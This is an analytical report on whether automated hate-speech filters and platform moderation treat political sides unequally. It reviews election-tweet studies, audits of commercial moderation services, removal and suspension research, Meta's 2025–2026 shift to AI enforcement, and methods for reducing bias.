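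Unlike the two election studies, PubFigs includes human judgements of abuse. Paid workers labelled 20,327 of the tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral, with eight people judging each one. The researchers first removed identifying details, which would have made it harder for workers to judge a tweet by its author. Of the 942 tweets they labelled hateful, 915 came from right-leaning figures. Coulter wrote 464 of these. Excluding her leaves 451 from right-leaning figures and 27 from left-leaning ones.

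However, the labels are not fully independent of the filter, because an earlier version of the model determined which tweets the workers saw. The researchers sent them every tweet it had flagged, plus an equal number it had passed. If that version overlooked left-wing abuse, the workers would rarely have seen any. If half of the 20,327 tweets were flagged, or about 10,160, then at least three-quarters of the flags were wrong by the workers' labels, since the workers considered only 2,364 of all the tweets hateful or abusive.

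The workers also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was only 0.12 even after the researchers had replaced the work of careless labellers. The eight workers had split four to four on most of the tweets labelled harmful, and the researchers counted ties as harmful. Requiring five votes would have removed most of the harmful labels and might have changed each side's share.

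The model flagged Ilhan Omar, a Muslim Democrat in Congress, more than anyone else on the left. When Yuan and Rizoiu read her flagged tweets, they found that many discussed Muslims and Islam, and that the words "muslim" and "muslims" appeared 438 times. They concluded that many of the flags were probably false positives, because the model had misclassified discussion of Islam as hatred of it.

The number of tweets the model flagged from most right-leaning figures also peaked before the 2016 and 2020 elections and fell sharply afterwards. Yuan and Rizoiu suggest that these figures may have tailored their campaign messages to a more far-right audience. But they counted flagged tweets without dividing by the total number of tweets, so people who tweeted more before an election would show the same peak.

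### More abuse or more error

A side's flag rate depends on its base rate of abuse, p, and on the filter's two kinds of error:

flag rate = recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

Cao and colleagues measured only the left-hand side of this equation, the overall rates of 18.9% and 21.4%. The table gives three hypothetical explanations that would each produce both rates if the filter catches 80% of abusive posts from either political side.

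| Explanation | Abusive posts, left | Abusive posts, right | False positive rate, left | False positive rate, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More error on the right's posts | 15% | 15% | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| More abuse from the right | 15% | 18.5% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Less abuse from the right, but much more error | 15% | 12% | 8.1% | 13.4% |

Collecting more posts would make the two flag rates more precise, but it would not show which explanation is correct. A second filter does not settle this either, because different models can make the same mistakes, as Wang and Song found. It is circular to use an unaudited filter to measure which side is more hateful and then use the result to defend the filter's unequal flags.

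A gap in flagging rates can come from the filter itself, as a comparison between languages shows. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool* describes a study of millions of tweets and thousands of Wikipedia texts, in which Perspective flagged German about four times as often. The researchers attributed the gap to the tool, but anyone who trusted its scores would have concluded that German speakers were unusually rude.

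To distinguish abuse from filter errors, people must label posts from each side independently of the filter. The table below compares four studies on this point, including *Measuring and Characterizing Hate Speech on News Websites*, which examined reader comments in 2020.

| Study | How it assigned sides | Human check of sides | Human labels for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Language model read each post | 100 posts | None |
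| Singh and colleagues | Language model read posts, replies and profiles | 384 posts and 384 replies | None |
| Yuan and Rizoiu | Well-known public figures | Not needed | 20,327 tweets, half of them apparently chosen because the filter had flagged them |
| *News Websites* | Political leaning of the news site | Leaning of the site, not the commenter | Random sample, with one overall result |

None of the four appears to report false positive rates and recall for each political side. PubFigs comes closest to having the necessary labels. Its makers could use them to calculate false positive rates, though the low agreement would make those rates less meaningful.

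*Measuring and Characterizing Hate Speech on News Websites* (2020) shows why even an overall accuracy check is useful. In its random sample, 53% of the comments flagged by Perspective's ordinary toxicity score were hateful, and the score caught 84% of the hateful comments. With Perspective's stricter "severe toxicity" score, 71% of the flagged comments were hateful, but the score caught only 52% of the hateful ones. The study used the stricter score so that comments with swear words would not automatically count as hateful. With either score, the errors were large enough to hide or create a modest gap between two groups of sites.

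*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) suggests which political posts such a filter misjudges. It compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings. Among comments that Perspective scored highly but people found acceptable, 82% of those examined involved profanity. Among comments that people found toxic but Perspective scored low, 17% were political, including an attack on Donald Trump made partly through hashtags. A party whose supporters swear would therefore appear more toxic than one whose supporters make accusations in hashtags, even if readers found both equally abusive.

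*Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) cites research on political communities in which Perspective was, on average, about as good as a single person's judgement. But that average does not show whether Perspective works equally well on posts from both political sides.

### Audits of commercial services

Audits with labelled test sets avoid the circularity, but most have compared identity groups rather than parties. In *Watching the Watchers*, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) sent labelled texts to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, without the companies' involvement, and recorded each service's scores and flags. One test set, ToxiGen, consists of machine-written statements that often imply hate without using slurs. Another, Jigsaw, contains longer, human-written comments in which the abuse is mostly explicit.

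| Service | Implicit hate missed (ToxiGen) | Explicit abuse missed (Jigsaw) | Harmless comments flagged (Jigsaw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52.0% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Google | 35.5% | 1.8% | 58.4% |
| Microsoft | 64.0% | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| OpenAI | 56.0% | 25.6% | 17.1% |

All four services missed far more implicit hate than explicit abuse. Google's missed the least of both, but only because it flagged so much, including more than half of the harmless comments. Amazon's strong result on Jigsaw may be misleading, since the auditors suspect Amazon trained its service on that dataset.

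For the word-swap tests, the team made 34 word pairs, each matching a minority term with its majority counterpart. They swapped these words in 25,738 pairs of simple template sentences and 9,190 pairs of more natural ones, then compared the scores. Most minority terms raised the score. The effect was usually small, but it was strongest for LGBTQ+ people and appeared in every service and sample. The services also flagged too much harmless speech about LGBTQ+ people and people of colour, and most failed to reliably detect hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people.

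*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, added Perspective and used about five million queries. In its tests, the word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so at least 185 flags were wrong. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless statements across ToxiGen as a whole but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Singh and colleagues' scores may therefore understate the toxicity of whichever side relies more on implication.

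The follow-up also traced some errors to particular words. Two researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 missed posts, along with estimates of how much each word had affected the score. Neutral sentences that seemed to be flagged only because they named a group made up 27% of the coded errors among Microsoft's false positives, 15% among OpenAI's and 6% among Perspective's. The filters were probably treating group names as signs of hate speech, since in one dataset annotators had labelled 85% of the sentences containing the tested minority terms as hate speech.

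Even these audits depend on the labels in their test sets. The researchers thought 10% of OpenAI's supposed false positives and 13% of Perspective's were hateful.

### From identity groups to parties

Filters can also learn to treat party names as signs of hate, but the effect may be smaller than for identity terms because party names are less closely associated with hate in the available data. In OLID, for example, annotators labeled tweets collected by searching for "liberals" as offensive only slightly more often than tweets in the dataset as a whole. Filters could also differ in which party's name they treat as the stronger sign of hate, depending on which name appeared with more abuse in their training text.

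Errors about identity groups can also affect parties indirectly. If Democrats write more harmless posts about gay people or Muslims, filters that overreact to words for those groups will wrongly flag more Democrats, as probably happened to Omar. If Republicans write more about violent crime, a filter that mistakes descriptions of violence for threats will wrongly flag more Republicans. An audit that tests only identity words cannot show which effect is larger.

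The false positive rates in these audits are high enough to matter for the election study. If 15% of the immigration posts on each side were abusive and the filter caught 80% of them, it would have to wrongly flag about 8% of the left's harmless posts and 29% of the right's to produce the flagging rates that Cao and colleagues found. In the 2024 audit, an earlier version of OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged 17% of harmless texts in one test set and 45% in another. Those test sets contain unusually difficult examples, so a rate of 29% on ordinary posts would be surprising but not impossible. Some of the immigration gap probably reflects a real difference in abuse, but nobody knows how much of it does.

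The most direct test of party names on a moderation service used OpenAI's filter from January 2023, so it is already old. Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 insults about each group. The filter protected Democrats more than Republicans, and it flagged insults to liberals more often than the same insults to conservatives. The choice of party label explained only 2.4% of the variation in scores. Both parties were among the least protected of the 78 groups, with Democrats 72nd and Republicans 77th. The conservative Manhattan Institute published the work, but anyone with access to that version of the filter could have repeated the test.

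OpenAI has since replaced the filter with the newer model that Cao and colleagues used, which is also one of the seven systems Fasching and Lelkes compared. In their comparison, it gave attacks on Christians an average score of 0.814, about twice its score for the same attacks on "woke people". The newer filter therefore still scores the same words very differently depending on the target, though this is not a fair left-right comparison, because religion is a protected characteristic, unlike being "woke".

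Given these results, the election study could be biased in either direction. If the newer filter still flags insults to Democrats more readily, it will flag more of the posts that the study classed as right-leaning, partly because they attacked Democrats. If it overlooks attacks on "woke people", it will miss some right-wing abuse. Swapping the parties' and candidates' names in the same 726,566 posts and running the filter again would help measure both effects. Newer audits have focused on identity groups, and none appears to have made such a swap its main test.

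## What platforms removed, and from whom

A flag affects a user only if the platform acts on it, so records of removals bear more directly on complaints of censorship than tests of filter scores do. But a missing post doesn't show whether a filter, a paid reviewer, the page's owner or the person who wrote it took it down. It may also have been removed under a rule unrelated to hate speech.

### Comments that disappeared from YouTube

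*Bias Misperceived* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2019) found that between January and June 2018, YouTube comments under right-leaning videos were 79% more likely to disappear than those under left-leaning ones. The gap vanished when the team matched similar comments. The same team later used this comparison to explain measures of fairness.

| Comments under | Disappeared, before matching | Disappeared, after matching |
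|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning videos | 2.35% | 2.51% |
| Right-leaning videos | 4.20% | 2.52% |
| Videos from moderate channels | 2.14% | 2.36% |
| Videos from strongly partisan channels | 3.65% | 3.57% |
| True videos | 1.92% | 1.17% |
| False videos | 3.42% | 3.32% |

Even after matching, comments under false videos were almost three times as likely to disappear as comments under true ones. Fact-checkers had rated more of the right-leaning videos false, and the comments under them contained more swear words. Jiang and colleagues concluded that such differences explained the original gap and that conservatives had wrongly attributed it to political bias.

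The study is relevant to hate speech because its swear-word category included racial slurs. But the category also included ordinary swearing, so the results don't show how often YouTube removed hateful comments from either side.

Both YouTube and channel owners can delete comments, and owners may mostly delete those by people who disagree with them. The team's simulation of users deleting their own comments could not account for this, because it chose the comments at random. If the owner of a right-wing channel deleted left-wing comments, the team would count them as removals from the right.

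The University of Michigan's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media feeds echo chambers* describes research that found political bias among volunteer moderators in more than a hundred Reddit communities. The bias was against comments that opposed the moderators' own views. Someone who saw only which comments were missing could easily blame a filter for the moderators' decisions.

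### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues reported in *Nature* in October 2024 that Twitter suspended far more Trump supporters than Biden supporters after the 2020 US presidential election. They sampled 9,000 people who had tweeted about the election, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) summarises the study.

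The team then compared the news the two groups had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, as did politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Even a politically neutral policy against misinformation would therefore probably lead to more suspensions of Trump supporters. The researchers did not rule out bias at Twitter, but they argued that the unequal suspension rates were not evidence of it.

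Twitter may have suspended many of these people for other reasons. The nine months after the election included the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, after which Twitter banned Trump. *Examining Factors Associated with Twitter Account Suspension* (2021), which compared suspended users with others after the same election, did not try to infer why Twitter had suspended any individual. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* (2022) summarizes earlier research that found suspended users swore more, used more derogatory words and tended to share more right-leaning news. Some of the suspensions may therefore have been for abuse. Mosleh and colleagues' main comparison concerned unreliable news, so it can't show whether Twitter enforced its hate-speech rules evenly.

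### When the measure of rule-breaking is biased

Matching can hide unfairness if the measure of rule-breaking is itself unfair to one side.

Suppose a platform and its auditors use the same list of unreliable news sites. Two parties, Harbour and Meadow, each have 1,000 supporters on the platform, and 400 Harbour supporters and 100 Meadow supporters have shared links to listed sites. The platform suspends 20% of the people who shared such links and 2% of everyone else, so it suspends 92 Harbour supporters and 38 Meadow supporters. An auditor who matches users by whether they shared a listed site finds no gap between the parties, because within each group their supporters have the same risk of suspension.

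Now suppose that 200 of the 400 Harbour supporters shared only links to an honest newspaper that the list's makers had wrongly rated as unreliable. With an accurate list, the platform would have suspended 56 Harbour supporters instead of 92. An auditor with an accurate list would also have found the unfairness, because among people who shared nothing unreliable, the platform suspended 6.5% of Harbour supporters and 2% of Meadow supporters.

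Mosleh and colleagues used ordinary people's ratings because critics had accused professional fact-checkers of bias against conservatives. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied another alternative to professional fact-checkers, Community Notes. In this system, users of X, formerly Twitter, flag misleading posts, and a flag counts only if a diverse range of users agrees. Users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

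An equivalent check for hate speech would need politically balanced labels for the posts themselves. These would be hard to produce, because the Democrats and Republicans among Weerasooriya and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about which comments were offensive. The auditor would have to decide whose judgement to use for matching.

Jiang and colleagues tested how far their YouTube result depended on fair fact-checkers. They first assumed a slight bias against the right and relabelled right-leaning videos rated "mostly true" as true. There was still no significant gap between removal rates for left and right. When they also relabelled videos rated "half true", comments under right-leaning videos became more likely to disappear than comparable comments under left-leaning ones. Assuming an equally strong bias against the left produced the opposite gap. The researchers did not believe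 that the fact-checkers were biased, but the exercise shows that such a bias can overturn the result of a matched comparison.

Matching on a channel's partisanship could hide bias too. The YouTube study found that strongly partisan channels were more common on the right than on the left. If a filter overreacted to angry partisan language, more of its mistakes would affect the right, and matching would make those mistakes look justified.

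### Conservative, transgender and Black users

For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 Americans about their politics and whether a social media site had taken down any of their posts in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Thirty-four percent of conservatives said yes, compared with 30% of liberals and 25% of moderates. The rate was highest among transgender people, at 46%.

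The difference between conservatives and liberals could easily be due to chance, as only 126 participants described themselves as conservative and 29 as very conservative. The researchers found a clearer difference between conservatives and moderates after adjusting for gender, race, age and other characteristics, with conservatives having about 1.8 times the odds of losing a post. The adjustment matters because transgender participants often had posts removed and only 10 of the 151 were conservative, so their removals raised the rates for the other political groups.

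Fewer people, 12% of the sample, had lost an account. After the same adjustment, the odds of losing one were about four times as high for transgender people as for others, about 2.9 times as high for conservatives as for moderates, and about 2.5 times as high for Black people as for white people.

The kinds of posts removed also differed between groups. Haimson and colleagues analysed longer answers from 207 conservative, transgender or Black people who had lost a post or an account. Conservatives more often described losing posts that were offensive, false or hateful, or that a site had judged to be so. Transgender participants described losing posts about being transgender, and posts that sites had classed as adult content but that seemed to follow the rules. Black participants often described losing posts about racism or racial justice. The researchers concluded that sites were mostly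 enforcing their rules when they removed conservatives' posts, but often removed transgender and Black people's posts by mistake or in unclear cases.

That conclusion depends on participants' own accounts, because the researchers could not check the posts. All four researchers disclosed that they were politically liberal and said they had tried to analyse the answers without considering participants' politics. A conservative team might have classed more of the conservatives' posts as unclear cases. The survey question also excluded removals that people accepted as fair, so a group that disputed more of its removals would report a higher rate even if sites treated everyone alike.

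Participants attributed 68% of the post removals to the site itself and 22.5% to another user acting as a moderator. They couldn't know whether software or an employee had made the site's decision. When a site classed a transgender person's post as adult content, the cause was more likely a nudity rule than a hate-speech filter.

### Hateful tweets that stayed online

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found that 80% of hateful tweets posted during a 24-hour period in September 2022 were still online five months later. Manuel Tonneau and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, drawn from a nearly complete record of public tweets from that period. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

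On the full sample, hateful tweets were only an estimated 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than others, with a margin of error that included zero. In a related comparison, scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Explicitly violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, although there were too few violent tweets to rule out a modest difference.

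These figures show that counting missing posts is a limited way to study a hate-speech filter. Among 100,000 typical tweets, about 290 would be hateful, and about 59 of those would disappear. The estimates suggest that 18% of the other tweets, or nearly 18,000, would also disappear. If a researcher compared the parties' missing tweets, almost all of them would therefore be tweets that were not hateful, and users had probably deleted many of those themselves. Suspensions are clearer evidence because only the platform can impose them, but they removed just 8.6% of the hateful tweets.

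Elon Musk bought Twitter a month after the tweets appeared, so the low removal rate could partly reflect his changes. Tonneau and colleagues attribute it mainly to the previous management, whose team stayed in place for about a month and did not promptly remove even the most obvious violent hate. According to leaked documents they cite, Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

The main results suggest that protection from hate on Twitter depended on language. The researchers simulated reviewers checking the tweets that software ranked as most hateful and most widely seen. With the number of reviewers Twitter reported for each language, these reviewers could have prevented a meaningful share of exposure to hate in English, French and German, but very little in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. A candidate in Brazil would therefore have had less protection from hateful attacks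 than one in Germany. The main results don't compare political sides, so it is unknown whether Twitter overlooked one side's abuse more than the other's.

### Meta's new rules and new reviewers

Meta changed its rules in January 2025 and then, in 2026, the way it enforced them. It loosened its restrictions on speech about immigration and gender and announced an end to its US fact-checking programme. It also said that it would usually wait for users to report less severe violations instead of searching for them automatically. This should reduce automatic mistakes, but it gives more influence to people who report posts. If Harbour supporters reported Meadow posts in large numbers and Meadow supporters seldom reported anything, even perfectly accurate reviewers would remove more Meadow posts.

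In March 2026, Meta announced more advanced AI systems for enforcing its rules. In May it announced 8,000 job cuts, some of them in the teams that deal with hate speech and disinformation, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a *Financial Times* report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of the work for some types of violation by the end of the year.

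On November 25, 2026, the *Guardian* reported that some Meta employees had warned that the new systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian* story by the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24.com, adds that some staff thought opaque AI systems could obscure contentious decisions. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that one employee said users now found it much harder to reach someone who could correct a mistake.

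Meta replied that everyone on its platforms was subject to the same rules and that "any claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless". It said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

These averages don't show whether the new systems treat political sides equally. Suppose human reviewers make 500 mistakes on Harbour posts and 500 on Meadow posts. A model that makes 13% fewer mistakes would make 870, but these could be 300 on Harbour posts and 570 on Meadow posts, which would leave Meadow worse off than before. The total could also rise if the model reviews more posts than people did. With 50% more posts and 13% fewer mistakes per post, it would make about 30% more mistakes.

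Meta also doesn't say who decided what counted as a mistake. If its own policy experts did, the result may mean that the model's decisions match theirs more often than ordinary reviewers' decisions do. The model would then be scored as accurate for reproducing any political slant in the experts' judgements.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, caught a large share of the hateful tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' sample only by wrongly flagging many others. The researchers gave the model no labelled examples, and Meta's systems may well do better. But a model can also repeat one mistake across thousands of similar posts within minutes, whereas different human reviewers would probably make different mistakes. A campaign whose supporters all share the same slogan would be especially exposed to such an error.

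### Takedowns in the 2026 campaigns

In October 2026, Meta faced complaints of election interference in Brazil and the United States. According to Wallace, the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, went to the country's electoral court on October 10 and accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also complained about Meta's automatic translation, which had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into one calling him a future president.

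On October 15, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied favouring either candidate and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula won the election on October 25, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine the company.

The best evidence of unequal treatment is a report in the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* on internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that the company had restricted Lula's accounts more than Bolsonaro's. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that differences in the errors between candidates undermined Meta's technical explanation. But a faulty system could affect two campaigns differently without political intent, for example if one posted more often or attracted more reports from opponents. Nothing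 in Wallace's account suggests that a hate-speech filter was responsible.

The American cases also seem to involve systems other than hate-speech filters. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a day of action to encourage early voting. Andy Stone, a Meta vice president, first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, he said the company's security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Either explanation suggests a system designed to catch spam or account misuse. Meta also blamed automation for wrongly removing the page of a Senate candidate in Florida.

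In Brazil, Meta promised that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Under that standard, a 90-minute suspension like the one in the No Kings case could have ended before anyone had to review it.

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a rise from about 18 a month to about 110. Meta may have taken down more accounts, but more people may also have heard of the group and reported their cases to it. The totals don't show what share of accounts Meta removed, or whether it removed more from one political side.

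### What outsiders can't see

To show that a hate-speech filter treated two parties differently, a researcher would need the removed posts and comparable posts that stayed online. The researcher would also need to know the users' politics, the rule the platform applied, and whether software or a person made the decision. None of the enforcement studies had all this information.

The largest public record of moderation decisions is a European Commission database. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to submit a statement of reasons to this database for each moderation action. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion of these statements from the eight largest social media platforms, covering March to October 2024. They found no meaningful change in enforcement around the European Parliament elections that June, even though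 several platforms had described special election measures in their official risk reports. TikTok, for example, had introduced new automatic measures.

The platforms' measures may have had little effect, or the database may have been too crude to show a larger one. Platforms often left out optional details, and earlier research had found that their entries conflicted with their own transparency reports. The Act also forbids platforms from including personal data in the statements, so researchers can't use them to compare how platforms treated each party's supporters.

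Other sources have become scarcer or are hard to check. Tonneau and colleagues studied tweets from 2022 because Twitter still gave researchers broad access to public data then. According to Tech Policy Press' *What does research tell us about technology platform censorship*, the US Federal Trade Commission received many anecdotes, some anonymous, when it asked the public about censorship by technology companies, and its staff would probably be unable to verify them. Wallace also cites an October 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them.

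Researchers can sometimes separate a filter's decisions from those of human moderators by sending it their own messages. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) used automated accounts to send test messages through the live chat filter on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and observed the filter's decision on each one. At its strictest setting, the filter flagged only 22% of the hateful messages. Researchers could use the same method to compare how a filter treats attacks on two parties' voters, but only on platforms where they can send test messages and see the filter's response.

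Counting removals would also miss posts that a platform leaves online but shows to fewer people. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) examined whether TikTok was quietly limiting the reach of one side on three contested political topics. It found no evidence of moderate or large suppression, but a small effect remains possible. The audit looked at overall reach, so it did not isolate the effect of a hate-speech filter.

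Courts can demand information that platforms don't give to researchers. Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to explain how its AI tool treated content about each presidential candidate. The electoral prosecutor's office told the court that Meta had not fully complied.

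## Ways to reduce the gap, and how well they work

Developers can try to narrow a political gap while collecting posts, having them labeled or training the filter, or when the platform acts on the filter's scores. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on race, dialect or words for identity groups, but few on political sides. In a review of earlier work, Civelli and colleagues say the effects of such corrections vary from task to task. Feng and colleagues tested a combination of partisan models, which raised overall accuracy, but they did not report whether it treated groups more equally.

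### Balanced sources and off-season text

A search for abuse leaves out many harmless posts, which a researcher can add back. In the naive Bayes example, the harmless posts with Harbour's and Meadow's slogans scored 0.60 and 0.10. Adding 200 harmless posts containing "Harbour First" would lower the Harbour post's score to about 0.20 and leave the Meadow post's at about 0.10. The scores of two posts calling migrants rats would also move closer together, from 0.96 and 0.64 to about 0.83 and 0.69. Extra harmless examples have helped Perspective's model with the word "homosexual".

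Wich and colleagues recommended politically balanced sources but did not train a filter on them. Balance is also hard to define. Equal numbers of posts from each party won't help much if one party posts official notices and the other posts arguments. Feng and colleagues warn that developers who balance a dataset by deleting text may exclude some people's political speech.

Training on posts from outside a campaign should weaken the link a filter learns between hate and that campaign's names. The nearest evidence comes from *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023), in which Jin, Mu and colleagues trained filters on Waseem and Hovy's racist and sexist tweets. Their best filter caught 84% of the abusive test tweets when the tweets were divided at random, but 40% when it was trained on older tweets and tested on newer ones. The dataset's makers had used an Australian cooking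 show's hashtag as a search term, and many of the newer tweets abused contestants whose names had hardly appeared in the older ones.

A Chinese dataset spanning eight years showed almost no such decline. Jin and colleagues think this may be because its makers searched for general terms such as "feminism" instead of current events. The language and the narrower subject, sexism, could also explain the difference. Jin and colleagues did not test election text or compare political sides.

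A filter needs to recognise the current campaign's insults, so text from outside election periods can't fully replace campaign text. Jin and colleagues cite Italian research in which training posts from closer to the test period helped greatly, while adding more posts did not. Mixing the two kinds of text is therefore more promising, but it combines different definitions of hate. Grimminger and Klinger concluded that the labels in their election corpus and in older datasets were not fully comparable. If most posts about one party came from the dataset with the broadest definition, a filter could learn to treat that party's vocabulary as a sign of hate.

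*Generalizing Hate Speech Detection Using Multi-Task Learning* (2022) offers a partial solution by training one model on several datasets and treating each as a separate task. This keeps the datasets' definitions of hate speech separate during training, but the platform still has to choose one when it acts on a post.

### Masking names and slogans

A developer can also hide names and slogans from the filter. In the Harbour example, hiding both parties' slogans would give the two harmless posts the same score, 0.20, and the two posts about rats the same score, 0.80. But the filter would lose information it sometimes needs, such as whether a post attacks a party's policy or its voters.

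Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, compared masking with a gentler method. They trained filters on posts from Gab and chose 25 group words, such as "muslim" and "gay", that a simple filter had treated as strong signs of hate. One version removed the words entirely. Another kept them but penalised the filter during training for relying on them:

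training loss = ordinary loss + α × sum of (importance of each group word)²

A word's importance is the average change in the hate score, across varied surrounding text, when the word is hidden. A larger α makes the penalty stronger. The team then ran the filters on 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the group words and counted every flag as a mistake.

| Filter | Recall on Gab posts | Precision on Gab posts | News articles wrongly flagged |
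|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 69.9% | 22.2% |
| Group words removed | 60.1% | 67.6% | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.0% | 70.2% | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 69.4% | 64.3% | 9.9% |

The strong penalty reduced mistakes on news articles as much as removing the words did. It lowered precision somewhat but avoided the drop in recall that came with removing the words. Recall varied by about 7 points between training runs of the first two filters, so the exact differences are uncertain. When the team used posts from the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront instead, removing the words hardly changed the error rate on news articles. Training with the penalty took about four times as long.

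The word list includes "democat", apparently a misspelling of "Democrat", but no word for Republicans. A list that covers only one party could create a new gap, and developers would have to update any list whenever a campaign produced a new slogan or nickname. Kennedy and colleagues did not report results by party.

Jin and colleagues came closer to masking campaign vocabulary by removing topic words their filter had relied on, most of them names and hashtags from the cooking show. The difference in F1 between the random and chronological tests fell from 12.9 points to 9.9, mainly because the score in the random test fell by 2.7 points. The filter did about as well as before on newer tweets. A platform that did this during a campaign might therefore lose some accuracy at first but see less decline over time.

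Other results are less encouraging. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022) reports that masking the names of communities reduced bias and slightly raised accuracy, but warns that masking loses information. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues trained a filter to rely less on swear words. The share of harmless tweets containing swear words that it wrongly flagged fell from 65% to 44%, but its overall F1 score fell from 92% to 86%. The share of harmless mentions of minority groups that it wrongly flagged rose from 10% to 14%, which suggests that making a filter rely less on one shortcut can worsen another.

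Prabhakaran and colleagues proposed, but did not test, swapping names instead of hiding them, either in the training text or when the filter runs. A platform could score each post once with each party's slogan and use the average. In the Harbour example, both posts about rats would then score 0.80 and both harmless posts 0.35. The filter would have to score every post several times, and it would ignore real differences in what a name implies.

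### Mixed annotators and corrected labels

Recruiting annotators from both parties prevents one side from outvoting the other on every post, but it does not produce neutral labels. In the earlier example of disputed posts about migrants, panels of five drawn from an evenly split pool would label 59% hateful, compared with 68% when two-thirds of the pool supported Meadow. Harbour supporters could still object that most of their side considers these posts acceptable.

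*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) studied specialised pools of African American and LGBTQ annotators, so its findings concern identity rather than party. Pofcher and colleagues' partisan models show that annotators' politics can affect a filter. That is a reason to expect that combining labels from annotators with different politics would help, but it doesn't show how much this would narrow the gap in errors between the parties' speakers.

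Correcting doubtful labels has worked better, at least for dialect. Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite tweets from African American English into the variety associated with white Americans. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a filter judged its rewritten version harmless, they changed the label. This affected 954 of 8,260 tweets. They checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them.

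| Training method | Harmless tweets in African American English wrongly flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Only the third of tweets the model found hardest | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Training on only the hardest tweets reduced errors on African American English, but narrowed the gap between Black and white authors only from 5.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Correcting labels narrowed it to 3.7 points, while F1 fell by less than a point. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3's rewrites in a real system, partly because the model had probably been trained on little African American English. They recommend human translators and annotators who speak the dialect. To find political bias in labels, researchers might show annotators the same post with the party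 names swapped and check whether the labels change.

### Predicting several groups' judgements

A model can learn to predict each annotator's label for a post and then take the majority of those predictions, instead of learning only the majority label. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built such a model for 27,665 Gab posts labelled by 18 people. It used one neural network for all the annotators, with a separate final layer to predict each person's label.

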